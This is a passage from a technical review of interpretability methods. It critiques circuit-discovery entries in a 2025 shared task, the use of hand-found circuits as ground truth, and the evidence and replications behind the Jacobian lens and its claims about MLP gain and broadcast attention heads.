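A competition in 2025 added eight methods from three teams to the benchmark. Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how the search selects edges. The usual greedy search starts at the output and works backwards, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far. They tried three changes:

- Bootstrapping: compute the scores on ten resampled copies of the training data, and drop edges whose average score isn't clearly positive or negative.
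- A ratio rule: fill a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores, then fill the rest by absolute size. With a ratio of 0.6 and room for 100 edges, at least 60 support the right answer, provided that many have positive scores.
- Integer programming: find the connected set of edges with the highest total score, instead of adding edges one at a time.

Bootstrapping addresses the problem that an edge's score can change sign from one sample to another, as it did for 9.1% of GPT-2 small's edges across ten samples of the indirect object task. But the filter is much weaker than its 95% confidence interval suggests, because Nikankin and colleagues divide the standard deviation across resamples by √10, when that standard deviation already estimates the score's standard error. With a cut-off near zero, an edge passes if its score is only 0.62 standard errors from zero, so about half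 of all edges with no effect would pass by chance. Using more resamples would let through even more.

The table shows bootstrapping and the ratio rule, each used alone, on the validation data.

| Model and task | CPR, greedy | CPR, bootstrapped | CMD, greedy | CMD, bootstrapped | CMD, ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.022 |
| Qwen 2.5, indirect object | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 | 0.022 |
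| Gemma 2, indirect object | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Gemma 2, easy ARC | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.055 |

Bootstrapping raised CPR in all six cases but made CMD worse in four, most of all for Qwen. Keeping consistent edges therefore helps find a circuit that does the task well, but often makes the circuit behave less like the model. The ratio rule improved CMD in three cases and worsened it in the other three.

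Nikankin and colleagues used these results to choose a combination of changes for each score, and tuned the ratio separately for each model and task. These choices can also produce selection bias. For multiple choice in Gemma, the combination chosen for CMD (integer programming with the ratio rule) beat the greedy search by 15% on the validation data but was 3% worse on the public test data. Across the six test cases, the chosen combinations improved each score in four and worsened it in two. Most of the CMD improvements were tiny, such as a drop from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small.

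The integer program found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the EAP-IG scores differ from the edges' true importance, which would limit how much a better selection rule can help.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on the private prompts. All three changes together gave a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 on indirect objects, about as good as EAP-IG or slightly better. But on multiple choice in Llama, the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG and 0.09 for EAP. Another team's entry, which scored whole paths through the model, had a CMD of 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small and 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. Success on GPT-2 small, where researchers have developed most of these methods, is therefore a poor predictor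 of success on other models.

One team got the highest CPR on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, 2.43, by averaging the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. EAP-IG with blended embeddings reached 1.85. Both methods had a CMD of 0.03, so averaging didn't bring the circuits any closer to the model.

### Hand-found circuits as the answer key

Researchers also test new methods against circuits that people found by hand, most often Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether its method reproduces circuits from earlier studies. *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls the indirect-object circuit "ground truth" and reports the percentage of that circuit's nodes that each method recovers in sets of 50 to 200 nodes. This is a true positive rate, which means little without the false positive rate, because a method that kept every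 node would score 100%.

Researchers find a circuit by hand through a search: they choose the prompts, the corruption and the output measure, patch components, and keep those with large effects. A gradient method that estimates the same patching effects is likely to pick the same components, even where patching gives misleading results. If the hand-found circuit omits a redundant head, a gradient method that also misses it is scored as correct, while a new method that finds it is scored as having a false positive.

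Partial agreement with a known circuit is hard to interpret. *CircuitKIT* compared EAP's top 15 heads for indirect objects with 15 heads from the published circuit. Nine were the same, whereas two random sets of 15 heads would share one or two. EAP's circuit restored the behaviour completely in a patching test and had a faithfulness of 0.88 under zero ablation. The six heads that differ could be EAP's mistakes, omissions from the published list, or alternatives that work equally well, and the overlap doesn't show which.

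The quality of the published circuits also varies. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* kept only the published circuit for each task and replaced all other activations with ones from other prompts. The indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of new prompts, but the circuit for completing Python documentation did so on only 34%. Circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned mask averaged 34.5% to 37.2% on the same task. None of these circuits explains the behaviour well, and scoring a method against the published one would penalise it for finding a slightly better circuit.

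A recovered circuit can also closely match the published one and still not work, because one missing edge can disconnect it from the output. Makou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that moderate overlap between two circuits doesn't predict how faithful they are. Recovering a published circuit is therefore useful for checking that a method runs correctly, but the recovered edges still need an ablation test.

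## A case in dispute: the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al.), which introduced the Jacobian lens, a gradient-based method for large models whose circuits are unknown. The lens lists the words that an activation tends to make the model produce. The paper also uses the lens to argue that MLP blocks amplify the directions for these words, and that a small group of attention heads relays them between positions. Although the lens does not search for circuits, these are claims about components, so they need the same controls as claims about circuits.

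### How the lens works

The lens for layer ℓ is an average Jacobian. It describes how a small change to the residual stream at that layer and position t changes the final-layer stream at the same position and at every later position t′. The average covers all these positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

To read an activation h, the researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual last steps:

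lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the readout is the few tokens with the highest scores. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

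An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the last steps directly to h. This assumes that early layers represent words in the same coordinates as the final layer. The Jacobian is meant to correct for any difference.

Averaging separates what an activation generally promotes from what it does on one prompt. Suppose adding a unit of some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 in every context, and raises the logit of "eight" by 2 in one context out of 100, such as a prompt about spiders' legs. On that prompt, the gradient would link the direction mainly to "eight". The average effects are 0.5 for "spider" and 0.02 for "eight", so the lens links the direction to "spider".

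The average also hides some effects. A direction has an average effect of zero if it raises a token's logit by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians averaged. In four open models, they found that the average Jacobian's singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) differed visibly from those of the Jacobians for individual prompts.

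The lens scores words instead of components, and unlike an attribution score, it doesn't use a corrupted prompt or a chosen output measure. A readout of "spider" therefore doesn't show which heads or MLP blocks produced the concept, or whether the model uses it on that prompt.

### The J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of them can generally reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such sum, which they approximate with a greedy search. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variance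 in the model's activations.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps made Sonnet 4.5 give the intended answer 70% of the time.

One objection is that the "spider" vector may already contain some of the vector for "8". Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The researchers also built representations of the intermediates from average activations, without using the lens, and split each one into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder, which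 held most of the variance, did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the concept's J-space coordinates fixed.

This is good evidence that J-space directions carry intermediate results on such questions, but it is less clear how widely the model uses them. If many parts of the model use the same "France" vector, replacing it with the "China" vector should change the answers about capital, language and continent. Such swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of 48 with number words. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them may not match the J-lens vectors.

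### Scoring MLP blocks and heads

Gurnee and colleagues then asked whether the model's weights favour J-space directions. For MLP blocks, they measured the gain of a direction v at layer ℓ:

gain(v) = length of the next MLP block's output for v / median length of its output for random directions.

For 2,000 J-lens vectors per layer, the gain was about 1 in the first third of the model, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. The gain was about 1 in every layer for the directions that individual neurons in the preceding MLP block write to.

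Gurnee and colleagues also measured the gain of features from a sparse autoencoder. They sorted the features by how strongly their lens readouts peak on a few tokens, then drew equal-sized samples from six bands. Features with the sharpest peaks had the highest gain, while those in the bottom half were close to the random baseline. They call the measurement a first approximation because they feed a block one direction at a time, whereas in normal use the block receives that direction mixed with everything else in the stream.

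For attention heads, the relevant matrix is W_OV, which converts what a head reads at one position into what it writes at another. The researchers scored each head on two properties:

- Gain is the average length of W_OV v over a set of directions, divided by the average for random directions.
- Label preservation measures whether the head's output for one token's vector resembles that vector more than it resembles the other tokens' vectors. The researchers compare this with the result for random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well scores zero.

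They ranked the middle-layer heads on gain and on label preservation, gave each head the worse of its two ranks, and kept the best 1% as "broadcast heads". A head ranked 3rd for gain and 40th for label preservation would count as 40th.

They repeated this selection for five other sets of directions: the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, three groups of autoencoder features, and the output directions of MLP neurons. The heads selected for J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both properties than those selected for any other set. Among the three groups of features, the one most aligned with the J-space had the highest-scoring heads.

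### Directions that later layers amplify

Ostrow and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to expect high gains. For a direction v of length 1, they show that the length of the average response is a product of three terms:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

The first, a(v), is the average size of the response to a small push along v. The other two lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high if the responses point the same way at different later positions, and ρ_c is high if they point the same way in different contexts. For instance, if a push along v produces a response of length 3 in each of two contexts, but in opposite directions, then a(v) is 3, ρ_c is 0 and the average response is 0.

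This product is largest for the leading directions of the average Jacobian, and each J-lens vector mixes the Jacobian's directions, with more weight on the leading ones. The lens therefore favours directions that later layers amplify consistently. None of the terms depends on how much of the activations' variance a direction explains, so it is unsurprising that the J-space explains so little of it.

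Ostrow and colleagues tested this on held-out text in the four open models. They compared the leading directions of the average Jacobian with random directions, with principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and with the output of two methods designed to find slowly changing or predictable patterns. The lens directions were more consistent than random ones in every model. Principal components also produced large responses, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the lens directions on this term from about the fifth direction onwards.

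Testing on new text rules out overfitting to the prompts used to compute the lens. But the lens selects directions for the product of these three terms, so it should do well on them. The result confirms what the lens selects for but doesn't show that the directions are special in any other way.

The same applies to MLP gain. J_ℓ depends on later layers, including the next MLP block, so some of the tenfold gain follows from the definition of the lens. Random directions, neuron outputs and most autoencoder features have no such advantage. A better control would replace the rows of W_U with random vectors and multiply them by the same J_ℓ. If the resulting directions also had a gain of 10, the gain would come from the Jacobian and not from any connection to words. Principal components would also be a useful comparison, because their responses were so large in Qwen3-14B.

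Evidence from earlier layers avoids this problem, because J_ℓ depends only on what happens after layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the neurons of the previous MLP block write along various directions. The strength was well above the random baseline for J-lens vectors, but not for the output directions of other neurons. The output matrices of the previous layer's attention heads gave a similar result. The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that earlier components write along its directions, so these results are better evidence that the model treats those directions differently.

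### Testing the broadcast heads

The selection of heads is more defensible than the MLP measurement. The study used the same rule to choose the best 1% of heads separately for each set of directions. Because the best 1% will look good for any set, this makes the comparison close to a selection-matched null. The rotated vectors are the most useful of the five comparisons, because rotation keeps their lengths and the angles between them while breaking their relation to the model's weights. However, the study used only one rotation, and a significance test would need at least 19.

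Rotation also can't show whether the heads respond to words or to whatever the Jacobian favours. The lens includes effects on later positions, and only attention carries information between positions in a transformer, so some heads must relay J-lens directions. The definition doesn't require those heads to be few or to preserve the labels so well. Gurnee and colleagues also computed a version of the lens that counts only effects at the same position. Repeating the head search with that version would show how much the result depends on including later positions.

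The researchers then set the outputs of the broadcast heads to zero at every position. As a control, they did the same to five random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers. In one test, they inserted a concept into the user's message by adding its J-lens vector and measured how often the model reported the concept when asked.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
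|---|---|---|
| Top 25 lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the model's top next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Inserted concepts that the model reports (54% with no heads removed) | 9% | Slightly above 54% |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the broadcast heads mainly change what the J-space contains and have little direct influence on the model's predictions. The comparison with random heads doesn't support this. Removing the broadcast heads displaced 33% of the lens tokens, about 2.4 times as many as removing random heads did, and changed the next token at 2.5 times as many positions. Removing random heads also affects the lens tokens more than the next token, so the broadcast heads seem to have a larger effect on both rather than a special effect on the J-space.

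The last row is stronger evidence. The researchers chose the heads from the weights alone, so they can't have fitted the choice to these prompts, and the drop from 54% to 9% is large. But the task requires the model to move a J-lens vector from one position to another, which is what they selected the heads for. The result supports the claim that these heads relay inserted J-lens vectors, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model depends on the heads in ordinary use.

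Several controls from earlier sections would strengthen the case:

- Five random sets are too few for a convincing p-value, and more would cost little compared with the rest of the study.
- The random heads match the broadcast heads by layer but not by activity. Heads with similar output sizes would be a stricter control, as would the heads already selected for rotated vectors or neuron outputs.
- Zero ablation can do damage of its own, so the result should also hold with mean or resample ablation.
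- A task such as copying random words would show whether the heads relay J-space content in particular or information in general.

### Nanda's replication

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 because its weights are private, but Anthropic released code for computing the lens on other models. It also published invited reviews as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one review, Nanda describes a replication he did with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from 25 prompts, which is probably enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens beat the older ones with as few as ten prompts.

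| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swap the concept that the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Compare the arrangement of J-lens vectors across layers | Similar bands of layers, but less distinct |
| Tell the model to think of a concept while it copies a text | Moderate success |
| Find intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typing errors | Success |
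| Find intermediate concepts in word associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Swap the intermediate step of a factual question | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Find and swap planned rhymes and arithmetic steps | Failure |

The result for factual questions matters most because it bears on the objection that swapping the intermediate works only by partly swapping the answer. The intermediate swap took effect earlier in Sonnet 4.5, which was evidence against this objection, but the Qwen results leave it open. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related in a simple linear way.

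Nanda suggests that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may have come from mistakes by the team or from a weaker model. The word-association test accepted only one answer, and a manual check found that related words ranked well above others. These explanations are plausible, but the team arrived at them after seeing the results. Repeating the tests with harder questions and a scoring rule fixed in advance would be more convincing.

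Nanda still believes that models store intermediate results in shared directions and that the lens finds some of them. The review raises more doubts about the details of the structural section, some of which may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. The replication didn't test MLP gain or the broadcast heads, so it provides no evidence for the claims about components. Nanda considers the lens good for generating hypotheses but less reliable for confirming them.

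### Models that reuse their layers

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the method to two models that run the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B passes each token through its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has a core of four layers, which they ran 16 times. They used Qwen 3.6 27B as an ordinary model for comparison and computed every lens from the same 1,000 prompts.

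Both looped models had directions that the lens could read and that changed the output under intervention. But the original method, which relates every layer to the final one, failed. In Ouro, it returned punctuation for the first three passes. When Wang and Reid computed a separate lens for the end of each pass, they found meaningful words from the second pass onwards. The lens can therefore miss content in an activation that is too far from the target layer for the average Jacobian to work.

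They examined the problem with the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which requires the concept "Italy" without naming it. In Qwen, they used the average Jacobian to predict the stream 39 layers later. The prediction resembled the real activation only slightly (a cosine similarity of 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match), yet "Italy" could still be recovered from it. Between passes of Ouro, the similarity was higher, at 0.31 to 0.45, but "Italy" could not be recovered. This is because training makes Ouro turn its state into something close to an output word at the end of each pass, and the next pass encodes it again nonlinearly.

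The prediction's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the lens works. Across those 39 layers, the Qwen lens agreed with the model's final output on only 2% of top tokens.

Wang and Reid also found that some of their results depended on the measurement method. Two findings based on the top eight lens tokens disappeared under the sparse decomposition that defines the J-space. In another test, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did. Their experiments are evidence that two looped architectures have readable directions, but researchers should check each finding with more than one readout.

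### A failed test on GPT-2

A self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium, and the Jacobian lens did worse almost everywhere. The main test used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens was ahead by one rank, 220 against 221.

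The code passed two checks. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed gradients matched the effects of small changes to the real network. The first lens used only 30 sequences, but a second with 150 gave nearly the same result. Sample size is unlikely to explain the result, since other teams got useful lenses from fewer sequences.

The choice of test is a bigger problem. Gurnee and colleagues had reported that their lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token at most layers of Sonnet 4.5, but better at finding intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 test didn't measure. The logit lens is also unusually effective on GPT-2, so there was less for the Jacobian to correct.

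A second test is harder to dismiss because it looks at later tokens, where the Jacobian lens should have an advantage if it captures what the model may say later, as it is supposed to. In GPT-2 small, it was 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens on each of the next five tokens. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the furthest. The Jacobian lens is therefore a poor way to forecast text in these two models. The test doesn't show whether it can find unspoken concepts in them, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a comparable J-space.

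One of the two artefacts that the GPT-2 experiments also exposed comes from token frequency. Both lenses end with the same fixed bias, which raises some tokens' scores whatever the activation contains. This bias had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency, so a lens can rank the right token fairly high just because that token is common. Without the bias, the typical rank at the earliest layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a rank of 40,992 is worse than a random order would give. The logit lens still did better at every layer.

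The other artefact briefly made the Jacobian lens look successful. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, all generic filler such as commas. The entries kept traced back to two coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream that are known to take extremely large values on almost any text. The reduced lens was returning common tokens regardless of the prompt. Scoring each readout against the answer to a different prompt would have revealed this, because a lens that ignores the prompt scores equally well against either answer.
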